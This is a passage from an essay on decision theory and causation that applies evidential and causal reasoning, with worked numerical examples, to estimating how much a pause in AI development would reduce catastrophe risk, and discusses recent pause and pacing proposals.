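James Woodward, whose conditions for an intervention are given in the section on specifying a pause, argues that a freely chosen action can be correlated with an outcome without causing it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes an experimenter who watches the air pressure and freely chooses to set a barometer's needle to match it. The reading still predicts the storm, even though her setting the needle does not cause it.

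Requiring that the act be unrelated to other causes of the outcome would not completely solve the problem. An experimenter who freely gives patients a useless drug may help them through the placebo effect, in which case they recover because of her act but not because of the drug. The president's emergency broadcast, discussed in the section on specifying a pause, raises the same problem.

Woodward's example of a badly designed clinical trial comes closest to a minister's situation. The patients' health subconsciously influences which of them an experimenter gives the drug to. His decisions are voluntary, and he doesn't know they are correlated with the patients' chances of recovery.

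The variant of the alarm example with private tests shows how such an influence could lead a minister to underestimate the risk. Without an alarm, 10% of worlds are dangerous, so she puts the risk at 3% with a pause and 5% without. But suppose her officials have picked up hints of the private results, and their unease affects her judgement without her noticing. In that variant, 60% of the worlds with a pause but no alarm are dangerous. When she decides to pause, she faces a risk of 18%, which would have been 30% without the pause.

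The policymaker is right that a pause cuts the risk by two fifths, but she thinks it removes two percentage points when it removes twelve. If she weighs only two points against the drawbacks of a pause, she may give up on it too soon.

Michael Dummett's correction to Ramsey helps to show where the minister's reasoning fails. Ramsey assumed that a present choice is irrelevant, for the chooser, to everything in the past. As Price recounts, Dummett pointed out that a person could coherently think her choice relevant to a past event if she had no way of knowing about the event before she acted. The danger of existing AI systems may be something the minister cannot know before she chooses. Her choice is independent of that danger only if the danger influences her solely through information that she has and has already taken into account.

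Price accepts that not every free act is an intervention, but replies that people treat their own voluntary actions as interventions by default and learn when to make exceptions. Woodward himself similarly suggests that someone who flips an unfamiliar wall switch and sees a light come on usually infers correctly that the switch controls the light, without any theory of interventions. Price compares this learning to a story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in which a man who works in a tie shop learns to correct his first impression of a tie's colour for unusual lighting. A minister could similarly learn to ask her officials why they are uneasy.

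### Circularity and causes that nobody can manipulate

The oldest objection to agency theories is that bringing something about is already a causal notion, so defining causation in terms of what agents can bring about would be circular.

Von Wright replied that the link between an action and its immediate result is logical. If the window does not open, nobody has opened it. Menzies and Price instead compared causation with colour. A child learns the word "red" from examples, without a definition, and in the same way everyone learns what it is to bring something about by doing it from an early age. Price has since given a simpler answer, that the theory should explain why people came to use causal concepts and should not try to define causation at all. This explanation requires our ancestors to have been agents, but not to have thought of themselves as agents.

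Woodward's own account also defines interventions partly in terms of causes, but he argues that this is harmless. To check whether an experimenter has intervened on who takes a drug, one needs to know how she chose those patients and whether she affected them in other ways, but not whether the drug works. If one had to know that first, the experiment could not be used to learn whether the drug works.

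In *Taking Control*, Strandin (2020) argues that the older agency theories fail mainly because their conditions are too weak to guarantee causation, and that strengthening the conditions enough makes the theories viciously circular. He considers Woodward's account viciously circular too if it is meant as a definition, but thinks part of it remains useful for explaining how people learn about causes from experiments.

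This dispute matters little for a risk figure, because a forecaster can say what she thinks a pause would do without defining causation.

Another objection is that many causes are beyond anyone's control. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but nobody can move the plates. Menzies and Price answered that such cases resemble ones people can manipulate, like seismologists' models of plate movement. Woodward replied that small models often fail to scale up, because processes that hardly matter in the laboratory become important over hundreds of miles. A model resembles the real thing in the relevant way only if the same causes are at work in both, so this notion of resemblance is itself causal.

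Price responds that Woodward needs some principle of this kind too. Everyone believes that there are causes inside the sun, where nobody will ever intervene, and they can only reach that belief by extrapolating from cases where people can intervene.

Whoever is right, the warning about scale applies to pauses. A company's two-week halt is a poor small-scale model of a twenty-year treaty because it gives rivals little time to react.

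### Whether causes depend on human beings

If causation depends on what agents can do, it may seem that there were no causes before there were agents. Menzies and Price answered this objection by again comparing causation with colour. People who think redness depends on how things look to humans can still say that sunsets were red before anyone saw them, because they apply the human standard to the distant past. Agency theorists can apply their own standard to the past in the same way.

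Price goes further than the 1993 paper by comparing causes to foreigners. Foreigners are real, but people on either side of a border apply the word to each other. He argues that causation could also look different from another position, and gives the example of a region of the universe where time's arrow points the other way. Its inhabitants would remember what we call the future, and they would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects, without either side being mistaken.

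Price points out that all humans deliberate from past to future, so they agree about which way causes run. We can therefore ignore creatures that deliberate from future to past when estimating the risk of a pause.

He also takes a more ordinary example from Woodward. If a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, people don't blame a stranger in a distant city, even though the patient would have lived if the stranger had turned up with the medicine. They don't regard the stranger's visit as a serious possibility. Woodward concedes that judgements about what is a serious possibility depend partly on people's interests and beliefs, and that this makes causal claims slightly subjective.

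Someone who thinks a treaty is politically impossible may blame a future AI catastrophe on a company's carelessness, while someone who thinks governments could easily have agreed to one may blame the governments. The two could still agree about the risk of catastrophe under a treaty.

### Causes of particular events

Agency theories deal more easily with kinds of events, such as pauses in general, than with particular events. Suppose a regulator orders a company to stop a training run at noon, and a power cut an hour later would have ended the run anyway. Most people would say the order stopped the run. But somebody who knew about the power cut in advance would have given the run no chance of finishing, with or without the order. The order was not an effective means of preventing the run from finishing, so on Menzies and Price's definition it was not a cause of the failure to finish.

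Looking at kinds of events doesn't help, because orders of this kind and power cuts both usually stop training runs, so both would count as causes. An agency theorist could describe the events more narrowly, as orders that take effect before anything else does, but "take effect" is a causal phrase.

A cause can even make its effect less likely. Suppose a golf ball is rolling towards the hole when a squirrel kicks it aside, and the ball then curves back over the uneven green and drops in. The kick caused the hole-in-one, but nobody who wanted a hole-in-one would arrange the kick.

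Woodward's approach works better for the power cut. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers a gunman who kills a victim while a second gunman stands ready to shoot if the first does not. If we intervene to stop the second gunman from firing, the victim's death depends on whether the first one fires, which identifies the first as the cause. Likewise, if the power stays on, whether the run finishes depends on the regulator's order. An agency theorist could borrow this method, but the account would then involve more than effective means.

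The difficulty affects claims that a particular pause averted a catastrophe, since something else might have averted it anyway, as with the regulator's order. It does not affect the minister's 11.1%, which concerns what a pause would do in general.

### Interventions without agents

Woodward holds that there is "nothing logically special about human action or agency". Whether an event counts as an intervention depends on its causes and effects, so natural events can qualify. If an earthquake destroyed the factories that make advanced chips and stopped all large training runs for a year, it would be an intervention on AI development, provided it affected the risk of catastrophe only by stopping the runs. What followed would then be evidence of what a pause does.

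Price could accept this. His theory concerns where the concept of a cause comes from, and people can extend that concept to events that involve no agent. Woodward describes this extension by distinguishing three kinds of agent. The first understands only the results of its own actions, so it might learn what happens when it pauses but nothing from others' pauses. The second recognises that the same relationship holds when other agents act. The third, which has a fully causal viewpoint, also sees that the relationship holds in nature, and would learn from the earthquake. Price calls this distinction a clear advance on his earlier work with Menzies.

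Woodward and Price still disagree about which notion, agency or intervention, explains the other. Woodward thinks that people are good at finding causes because their actions are often interventions, and that what counts as an intervention does not depend on anyone existing. Price thinks that the notion of an intervention still partly reflects the agents who developed it. He imagines a distant region connected to ours only by two wormholes. Clocks sent through one wormhole arrive running in the opposite direction from clocks sent through the other. What we could bring about in the region would depend on which wormhole we used, so there would be no single answer about which way causation ran there. Someone who insisted that there was one would have no way to discover it. Price concludes that a more objective account than his own leads to scepticism.

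Van Aken thinks Price and Woodward are both slightly mistaken and agree on more than they admit, since both accept that causation is objective only in a relative sense. A wormhole is a weak reason to doubt the objectivity of causes on Earth, where the two would draw the same diagram of the alarm example.

### Whether the figure depends on who asks

Woodward and Price would both reject an argument against pausing that compared the observed figures of 22.4% and 12.2%. On Woodward's account, these figures do not describe what happens under an intervention. On Price's, they are the probabilities an onlooker would assign, and a minister who used them to decide would be treating her own decision as somebody else's.

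Price and Woodward would also explain other differences between figures differently. In the section on specifying a pause, imposing a brief company halt on every world left a risk of 16.7%, and imposing a treaty left 7.4%. A company's chief executive can order only the halt, while several governments acting together can agree on the treaty. If all of them ask about "the risk if we pause", Price would say the answer depends on who is asking, because they control different things. Woodward would say they are asking about two different interventions, each with a risk that is the same for everyone.

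Once the question states who halts what, for how long and by what means, this disagreement does not affect the number. The chief executive and the governments would both put the risk under a treaty at 7.4% if they shared the beliefs in the example. If their beliefs differed, their figures would differ too, just as two people's estimates of tomorrow's rainfall would, and neither philosopher would conclude anything about causation from that.

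In practice, most mistakes will come from using an observer's probability when a decision-maker's is needed. An analyst advising a minister should start from the test results the minister will have seen by the time she decides, and from the specific pause she has the power to order.

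## Which figure evidential and causal decision theory use

Decision theorists disagree about whether a minister deciding whether to pause should ever use the figure an onlooker would give. Evidential decision theory weights an act's outcomes by their probability conditional on the act, so it uses evidential figures. Causal decision theory weights them by the probability that the act would bring them about, so it uses interventional ones. Applied carelessly to the alarm example, evidential decision theory favours not pausing, although a pause would lower the risk. Its defenders reply that a decision-maker who takes account of everything she knows will not make this mistake. On their view, she can safely act on an ordinary conditional forecast if it takes account of everything she knows.

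### Two rules for expected value

Richard Jeffrey set out the evidential rule in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965:

V(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × value of the outcome

Suppose a future without a catastrophe is worth 100 and a future with one is worth 0, and leave aside for now any downsides of the pause itself. The observed risks of 22.4% with a pause and 12.2% without one then give expected values of 77.6 and 87.8, so a minister who uses these figures will not pause.

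The causal rule began with a 1972 letter to David Lewis in which Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing P(outcome | act) with the probability of a conditional, "if I did this, that would happen". Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed the idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They called Jeffrey's quantity "value", meaning how welcome the news of the act would be, and their own "utility", meaning how well the act serves the agent's goals.

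Such conditionals cause trouble when chance is involved. If a pause in a dangerous world leaves a 30% chance of catastrophe, there may be no fact about whether a catastrophe would happen if there were a pause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes how Brian Skyrms avoided the problem by averaging over the factors that the agent cannot influence:

U(act) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(outcome | K, act) × value of the outcome]

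Here K is a full description of those factors. Lewis's 1981 version, which averages over hypotheses about what depends causally on the act, gives the same result under ordinary assumptions. In the alarm example, K only has to say whether AI is dangerous, which is true in 37% of worlds:

U(pause) = 0.37 × 70 + 0.63 × 100 = 88.9

U(no pause) = 0.37 × 50 + 0.63 × 100 = 81.5

So the minister should pause. Both rules use the same risk for dangerous worlds and the same risk for harmless ones. But Jeffrey's rule gives dangerous worlds a weight of 75% for a pause and 24% for no pause, while the causal rule gives them 37% in both cases.

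### The smoking lesion

The standard objection to the evidential rule uses a medical case with the same structure. In it, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Susan knows all this and would enjoy smoking, but she cares much more about not having cancer. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so Jeffrey's rule seems to imply that she should abstain, even though abstaining can't protect her.

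Almost everyone thinks this is bad advice, according to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. Opinion is much more divided on Newcomb's problem, which started the debate when Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left the box empty if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Jeffrey's rule favours taking only the closed box, because that is good evidence that the million is there, while the causal rule favours taking both, because the contents are already fixed.

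In the alarm example, danger corresponds to the lesion and a pause to smoking. The closest match to the smoking case is the variant from the first section in which a pause does nothing and the observed risks are 37.4% with a pause and 12.2% without. In the original alarm example, evidential decision theory's advice is worse than it is for Susan, who would only miss out on smoking. A minister who follows it and refuses to pause leaves the risk at 18.5% when she could have lowered it to 11.1%.

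### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells, the best-known defender of the evidential rule against such cases, claimed that the rule gives "the same prescriptions" as causal decision theory. In his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*, he argues that the apparent counterexamples leave out something the agent knows.

The argument starts by asking how the lesion makes anyone smoke. Presumably it gives them an urge, or "tickle", and Susan can tell whether she has it. If she does, she already has reason to think she has the lesion, and lighting a cigarette tells her nothing more. If she doesn't, she can be fairly confident that she is healthy, and smoking would not change that either. In both cases

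P(cancer | smoke, urge or not) = P(cancer | don't smoke, urge or not),

and because she enjoys smoking, Jeffrey's rule now favours it.

For anyone who has no noticeable urge, Eells relied on what *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) calls a "metatickle", the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. He held that a common cause can affect a rational agent's acts only through her beliefs and desires, so an agent who knows them already has whatever evidence her act could give her.

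Arif Ahmed has made the fullest recent case for the evidential theory. In *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), he recommends considering what decisions reveal instead of what they cause. His *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) has a section on the tickle defence, which he endorses.

A minister deciding on a pause is better placed than Susan, because the minister's tickle is a public event, a failed safety test, which she can learn about without examining her feelings. Once she knows the result, Jeffrey's rule requires her to use probabilities that take it into account. After an alarm, she compares a 30% risk with a pause to a 50% risk without one. If there has been no alarm, she compares 3% to 5%. The causal rule gives her the same figures, so she should pause in either case. Comparing 22.4% with 12.2% was a mistake because those are the probabilities of someone who does not know whether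 there has been an alarm.

### Proving the agreement

The two rules agree because of an assumption in the alarm example's diagram, which is that danger leads to a pause only by causing an alarm. Once the minister knows whether there has been an alarm, danger makes a pause neither more nor less likely:

P(pause | danger, alarm) = P(pause | alarm)

In this proof, "alarm" stands for whatever she has learned, including that there was no alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of danger given a pause:

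P(danger | pause, alarm) = P(danger | alarm) × P(pause | danger, alarm) / P(pause | alarm)

By the assumption, the last two terms are equal and cancel, which leaves

P(danger | pause, alarm) = P(danger | alarm).

So a pause is no evidence of danger for someone who knows about the alarm. The risk given a pause is an average over dangerous and harmless worlds:

P(catastrophe | pause, alarm) = Σ P(catastrophe | danger, pause) × P(danger | alarm)

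The right-hand side is the probability that Skyrms's rule uses, with danger as K and the minister's current beliefs as the weights. For example, 10% of worlds without an alarm are dangerous, so the risk with a pause and no alarm is 0.10 × 30% = 3% on either rule. The same steps work for not pausing. The two rules therefore give each option the same expected value, whatever values the minister assigns to the outcomes.

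The proof also requires that a pause works equally well whatever led to it, as the example assumes, and that she gives each option a probability above zero. Jeffrey's rule divides by the probability of the act, so it is undefined for an act she is certain she won't perform.

### When the decision carries other evidence

The proof fails if danger can influence the decision in a way the minister has not noticed. In the variant with private tests, when there is no alarm, the observed risk is 18% with a pause and 2.2% without one. Suppose a minister knows these figures but can't tell whether rumours about the tests have affected her judgement. On Jeffrey's rule she should not pause, because pausing would be evidence of danger. On the causal rule she puts the probability of danger at 10%, calculates a risk of 3% with a pause and 5% without one, and pauses.

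Eells would tell her to pay attention to her own inclination. If she notices that she is leaning towards a pause, and gives this as much weight as an observer would, she should raise her probability of danger to about 60%. Under both rules, she then compares 18% with 30% and should pause.

But people don't always know their own motives. Paul Horwich objected that an agent may know that her beliefs and desires led to her choice without knowing how. Schwarz adds that a rational person need only choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she can do that without being able to list them. Ahmed suggests that Susan would learn about her desire by deliberating. Schwarz replies that while she is undecided, smoking would still be bad news, and that once she is certain that she will smoke, the expected value of not smoking is undefined.

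Ahmed also has an argument that requires less self-knowledge. Suppose Susan knows that smoking would be worse news than abstaining, and that this would be her only reason to abstain. Then by abstaining she learns that she follows the evidential rule, but nothing about the lesion, so smoking was not worse news after all. Schwarz is not sure he follows this reasoning, and he describes a case that it doesn't cover. Everyone with the lesion has an overwhelming desire to smoke, and would want to even if it gave them cancer. Susan does not have the lesion, but cannot tell. In that case abstaining would be good news, and Jeffrey's rule wrongly recommends it.

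Ahmed's argument identifies what is wrong with the 2.2% figure. That figure applies to governments that chose not to pause because their tests had found little danger. A minister who calls off a pause only to avoid bad news has no such test results, so she has no reason to expect the same low risk.

Danger could also influence which decision theory people use. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a lesion that has this effect, which people could not detect by knowing their own beliefs and desires. It also gives the reply that a realistic lesion must cause smoking among people who have never heard of it, for whom the two theories don't conflict. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explicitly assumes that the lesion affects neither the agent's decision theory nor her model of the world, by adding both to the causal diagram with no arrows from the lesion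 to either. Under that assumption, if everybody chose by one of the two theories, the lesion would have no effect on who smokes. Similarly, danger can influence whether a government that follows either theory pauses only by changing what it believes or which theory it follows.

### When an order might not be carried out

A minister can order a pause, but developers may not obey. Armendt's *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) uses a similar gap between choice and act to criticise Eells, with an example from Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners who think alike each decide whether to inform on the other. Each may slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and their slips tend to match. A prisoner who knows his own beliefs and desires perfectly still can't predict his slips, so his act remains evidence about what the other prisoner does.

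The same problem arises if obedience depends on danger. Suppose that there has been no alarm and the minister orders a pause. Developers who know from private tests that their systems are dangerous always obey, and the rest obey half the time. An obeyed order is then evidence of danger:

| No alarm | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minister orders a pause | 3% |
| Minister orders a pause and developers obey | 5.5% |
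| Minister does not order a pause | 5% |

The minister controls only the order, so she should compare 3% with 5%. Comparing the last two rows instead would make pausing look slightly harmful. Ahmed similarly says that an agent who might slip is choosing whether to try to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the lesion.

Eells worked out a different reply with Elliott Sober. *Common Causes and Decision Theory* bases the defence on assumptions about rational deliberation instead of causes. One is that the agent believes her slips are random with respect to the outcome. Eells and Sober argue that the less random the slips are, the less appropriate it is to apply any theory of rational choice. Armendt disagrees, because an agent whose slips are biased still has a real choice unless the slips make one act inevitable. He seems to be right, since the minister's order cuts the risk from 5% to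 3% however unevenly developers obey.

### Choosing a rule before the evidence arrives

A government sometimes has to decide before it knows whether there will be an alarm, as when a legislature votes in January on a law requiring a pause for the whole year. If its advisers report risks of 22.4% with a pause and 12.2% without, it will reject the law. Yet it would favour a pause if it knew an alarm was coming, and also if it knew one wasn't.

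Evidential decision theory does not require this inconsistency, because the act being evaluated is passing the law, and passing a law in January is not evidence of an alarm in June. If the vote is unrelated to the danger, the risk under both theories is 11.1% with the law and 18.5% without it.

But the vote may be correlated with danger. Suppose legislators hear rumours from AI developers, and pass such laws in 30% of dangerous worlds and 10% of harmless ones. Then 64% of worlds with the law are dangerous, compared with 31% of worlds without it. The observed risks are 19.1% with the law and 15.7% without, so a legislator following Jeffrey's rule would vote against it. If legislators know which rumours moved them, they can condition on those, and the two rules agree again. A forecaster who must compare possible laws years before the vote has no rumours to condition on, so she should use the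 interventional figures.

### Bets on observed and imposed events

In *Causality* (2017), the economist Pablo Schenone shows how a person's bets can reveal both kinds of belief. The decision-maker first chooses a policy, which sets the values of some variables and leaves the rest to nature. She then bets on the variables left to nature.

In Schenone's example, Alex can bet on whether a Mr Kane earns more than $100,000 a year. She might bet after observing that he earned a college degree, which suggests that he is able, or after forcing him to get one, which gives her no evidence about his ability. The second kind of bet reveals what Schenone calls an "intervention belief". Alex considers one event more probable than another under a given policy if, with that policy in place, she would rather win a dollar if the first event happens than if the second does.

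Someone with the beliefs in the alarm example would pay up to 22.4 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if there is a catastrophe, once she has observed a pause. If she has imposed the pause herself, she would pay up to 11.1 cents. (As with the markets, the catastrophe has to be a milder one than extinction, and she has to be indifferent to risk over such small sums.)

Schenone also uses bets to define causation. One variable causes another if, with everything else held fixed, forcing the first to a different value changes how a bettor bets on the second. With a few further axioms, her beliefs correspond to a causal diagram, and with one more, her intervention beliefs equal Pearl's do-probabilities. This last axiom requires that once she knows the values of all of a variable's causes, it doesn't matter to her whether she observed those values or imposed them. A forecaster who thinks an imposed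 pause works worse than a voluntary one would violate this axiom, unless her diagram includes whatever makes the difference, such as public support.

Schenone assumes that the state space is complete, meaning that it includes every confounder. The decision-maker need not know what every variable is, because she can add one for "unknown but possibly existing" influences. But she still has to specify how strongly that variable affects pauses and catastrophes before her bets on an imposed pause have a definite price.

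Schenone's account does not settle the dispute between the two decision theories because its premise is that the decision-maker's policies are interventions. An evidentialist can accept that Alex's bets should differ and still ask whether an ordinary choice resembles forcing Mr Kane to take a degree.

### Whether Pearl's objection succeeds

Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, calls conditioning on an act "inappropriate" for calculating expected utility because it leads to absurd choices. Patients would avoid the doctor to lower their probability of being seriously ill. Doctors would recommend a drug to men and to women, but not to a patient whose sex they did not know. He writes that research on causal models has settled the debate by defining the probability of an outcome under an action.

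These examples show that one shouldn't base a decision on correlations in a population. They are less effective against Jeffrey's rule when it uses everything the agent knows. A patient who feels ill already has evidence of illness, and staying at home doesn't weaken it. Schwarz reports that Ahmed rejects most of the supposedly realistic counterexamples.

Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that probabilities after an intervention can themselves be treated as a certain kind of conditional probability. The lottery question illustrates this, because the 11.1% is a probability conditional on a lottery having imposed the pause. But merely replacing "a pause happens" with "someone intervenes to pause" in Jeffrey's formula isn't always enough. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, explains a problem that Reuben Stern raised in 2017. Suppose a forecaster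 is evenly divided between two hypotheses, and that on both of them a pause has no effect:

| | Chance that someone intervenes to pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 90% | 90% |
| Second hypothesis | 10% | 10% |

Learning of an intervention would raise the forecaster's probability for the first hypothesis to 90%, and her risk of catastrophe to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. Without an intervention it would be 18%. She would conclude that intervening is dangerous, although she is certain it does nothing. Stern proposes working out the risk under each hypothesis and averaging the results with her original, even weights, which gives 50% either way. Schwarz points out that this is essentially the rule of Lewis and Skyrms, and he thinks it makes the notion of an intervention unnecessary. Pearl's method also gives 50% if the forecaster includes the choice of hypothesis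 in her diagram as a confounder.

Pearl is therefore right that a minister should use the interventional figure for the link between danger and pauses. The evidential rule gives the same answer when she knows everything that influences her decision, and a worse one when she doesn't. Howard Sobel argued that even when the evidential rule recommends the right act, it does so for the wrong reason. The minister's case for a pause doesn't depend on what the pause would reveal.

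Pearl's claim to have settled the whole debate is harder to accept, because causal models tell an agent what an act would bring about, and evidentialists deny that this is all that matters. The disagreement could affect the decision whether to pause if two governments think alike. Suppose AI is known to be dangerous and each government must decide in secret. The risk is 30% if both pause, 50% if neither does, and 55% if only one does, because the other then races ahead. Each government thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will pause, but a 90% chance if it pauses itself, because they usually reach the same decision.

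| | Risk if it pauses | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential rule | 32.5% | 50.1% |
| Causal rule | 52.5% | 50.5% |

Here the evidential rule favours a pause and the causal rule opposes it. Schwarz reports that the only realistic conflicts between the rules that Ahmed admits are versions of the Prisoners' Dilemma like this one, and that neither answer is obviously wrong. Eells would say that a government that knows its own reasons has already learned all it can about the other government's reasons. If each government could see the other pause and respond, its pause would influence the other's decision, and both rules would have to count that influence.

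## Comparing pause policies with the right figures

A government can do more than choose between pausing today and not pausing. It can decide in advance what would make it pause, and each such policy has its own interventional figure. The alarm example gives these:

| Policy | Worlds that pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0% | 18.5% |
| Present behaviour | 25% | 14.8% |
| Pause if and only if there is an alarm | 30% | 12.5% |
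| Always pause | 100% | 11.1% |

"Present behaviour" means that governments act as the example assumes, pausing after 60% of alarms and in 10% of worlds without an alarm. The observed figures of 22.4% and 12.2% do not belong in the table because neither is the risk that would result from a policy.

### Rules that respond to evidence

A government that adopts the alarm rule does not fix whether there will be a pause. It fixes how the pause depends on the alarm, so the arrow from alarm to pause stays in the diagram. Pearl treats such a rule as an intervention in its own right and works out its effect separately for each state of the evidence:

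P(catastrophe | do(rule)) = Σ P(catastrophe | do(what the rule prescribes), evidence) × P(evidence)

For the alarm rule this is 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 12.5%.

The method also covers policies that leave something to chance. Under present behaviour, the average risk is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38% after an alarm and 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.8% without one. The overall risk is therefore 0.30 × 38% + 0.70 × 4.8% = 14.8%. So an ordinary P(doom) is also an interventional figure, for the policy of letting everyone do what they would have done anyway.

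Several people have proposed rules of this kind for AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry body that would test the most capable models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi proposes that any developer that fails testing and safety requirements stop training until it passes. OpenAI has a rule that depends on what its rivals do. It changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

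### What each pause buys

The alarm rule pauses in 30% of worlds and lowers the risk by 6.0 points compared with never pausing. Always pausing lowers it by another 1.4 points but adds pauses in the other 70% of worlds. In the 10,000 worlds, the 3,000 pauses after an alarm prevent 600 catastrophes, or one for every five pauses. The 7,000 pauses without an alarm prevent 140, or one for every fifty.

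The extra 1.4 points would be reason enough to pause everywhere if pauses had no downsides. But Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so a long halt could lead to many deaths by delaying those cures. Money is also at stake, since roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

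Suppose a government considers a pause as bad as some number of extra points of catastrophe risk. Pausing after an alarm is worthwhile if that number is below 20, and pausing without an alarm only if it is below 2. A government that puts the number between 2 and 20 should prefer the alarm rule. If the number is 5, for example, the combined loss from catastrophe risk and pausing is 18.5 points for never pausing, 14.0 for the alarm rule and 16.1 for always pausing.

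A pause could also do harm if there has been no alarm, perhaps because rivals who see no danger would use the time to get ahead. Suppose it raises the risk in those worlds from 5% to 8%, and its effect after an alarm is unchanged.

| Policy | Pause always helps | Pause harms if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Present behaviour | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| Pause if and only if there is an alarm | 12.5% | 12.5% |
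| Always pause | 11.1% | 14.6% |

The alarm rule is now the best policy even if pausing has no drawbacks beyond its effect on risk. An adviser who compared only always pausing with never pausing would correctly find, using interventional figures, that always pausing cuts the risk by 3.9 points. Because she left out the alarm rule, she might recommend pausing everywhere, although it makes 70% of worlds more dangerous.

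### What advocacy is worth

Most people who care about a pause, such as campaigners, donors and voters, can only make one more or less likely. In Pearl's terms, they intervene on the probabilities in the present rule, the 60% and the 10%, and what they achieve depends on the worlds in which they change the decision.

Suppose a campaign leads the government to pause in 100 of the 10,000 worlds where it otherwise would not have. If all 100 have had an alarm, the campaign prevents 20 catastrophes, because a pause there cuts the risk by 20 percentage points. If none has, it prevents 2. But if pausing without an alarm raises the risk, as in the last table, the campaign causes 3 extra catastrophes instead.

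A donor who used the observed figures would think the campaign was dangerous, since risk is 10.2 points higher in worlds with a pause than in worlds without one. A donor who used the difference between always and never pausing would conclude that the campaign reduces risk by 7.4 points for each pause it causes. That is right only if alarms are as common in the worlds where the campaign causes a pause as in all worlds. The reduction is probably larger if officials are most open to persuasion after an alarm, and smaller if they would pause after an alarm anyway.

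A campaign may also affect the risk without causing a pause. One objection to public campaigning in 2023 was that companies under pressure would replace useful safety work with work that looks good to the public. In the example, a campaign that adds ten points to the chance of a pause, whether or not there is an alarm, lowers the overall risk by only 0.74 points. Side effects that raised the risk in every world by about a twentieth would cancel that reduction.

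Preparing for a pause is another way to influence the decision. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown. thezvi praises the statement for separating preparation from a slowdown, because people can support preparation without agreeing that it is time to slow down.

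In the alarm example, such tools could make a pause after an alarm both more likely and more effective. If every alarm led to a pause, the overall risk would fall from 14.8% to 12.4%, although the risk in worlds without an alarm would stay the same. Dawn Song, a Meta vice president who signed, argues that nobody can reliably build such capabilities during a crisis, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* reports. If an improvised pause after an alarm left the risk at 40% instead of 30%, the alarm rule would lead to catastrophe in 15.5% of worlds, about three percentage points more than with a prepared pause.

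Danny Sawyer of Google, one of the signatories, thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. Leo Gao of OpenAI also signed, but he thinks humanity must slow the race to survive. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of how either man expects a slowdown to affect the risk.

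### Whether a pause would lower the risk

Supporters and opponents of a pause disagree about the inputs to these tables. Their arguments have changed since the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, partly because AI systems have changed.

In 2023 Amodei thought a pause made little sense, because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant extent. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. On this view, imposing a pause in 2023 would have barely changed the risk.

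Other people who worried about AI preferred a conditional pause, which starts when tests show that a model is dangerous. They argued that researchers would then have more capable models to study and that far more people would support the halt. Their critics replied that treaties take years to negotiate, so a government that waited for the evidence would have nothing ready. The two sides disagreed about whether a pause that starts after such a test result can still lower the risk to about 30%.

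Amodei now believes that another year or two before models reach critical capability levels could "greatly reduce the risk". He says he changed his mind because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who hears him call for slower progress therefore learns about the danger as well as his policy.

His claim depends on developers using the time to advance alignment. In the earlier safeguards example, the risk is 11.1% with a pause, but 3.7% with a pause and guaranteed safeguards. Quoting the lower figure as the effect of a pause would assume that the pause succeeds. Amodei's remark is conditional in the same way, and he does not estimate either the reduction in risk or the chance that companies would use the time well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work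 he has in mind, which includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and longer testing. His policy is also not a pause in the usual sense, since he says pacing does not mean halting training.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that independent auditors verify how AI companies use their computing power, and that the share used to make models more capable be capped. In their illustration, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and increases the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

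This need not contradict Amodei. A pause that cuts the risk from 50% to 30% reduces it greatly but is still not enough. However, Larsen and Dean estimate a delay, and converting that into a risk requires a further judgement about how much a year of delay reduces the risk.

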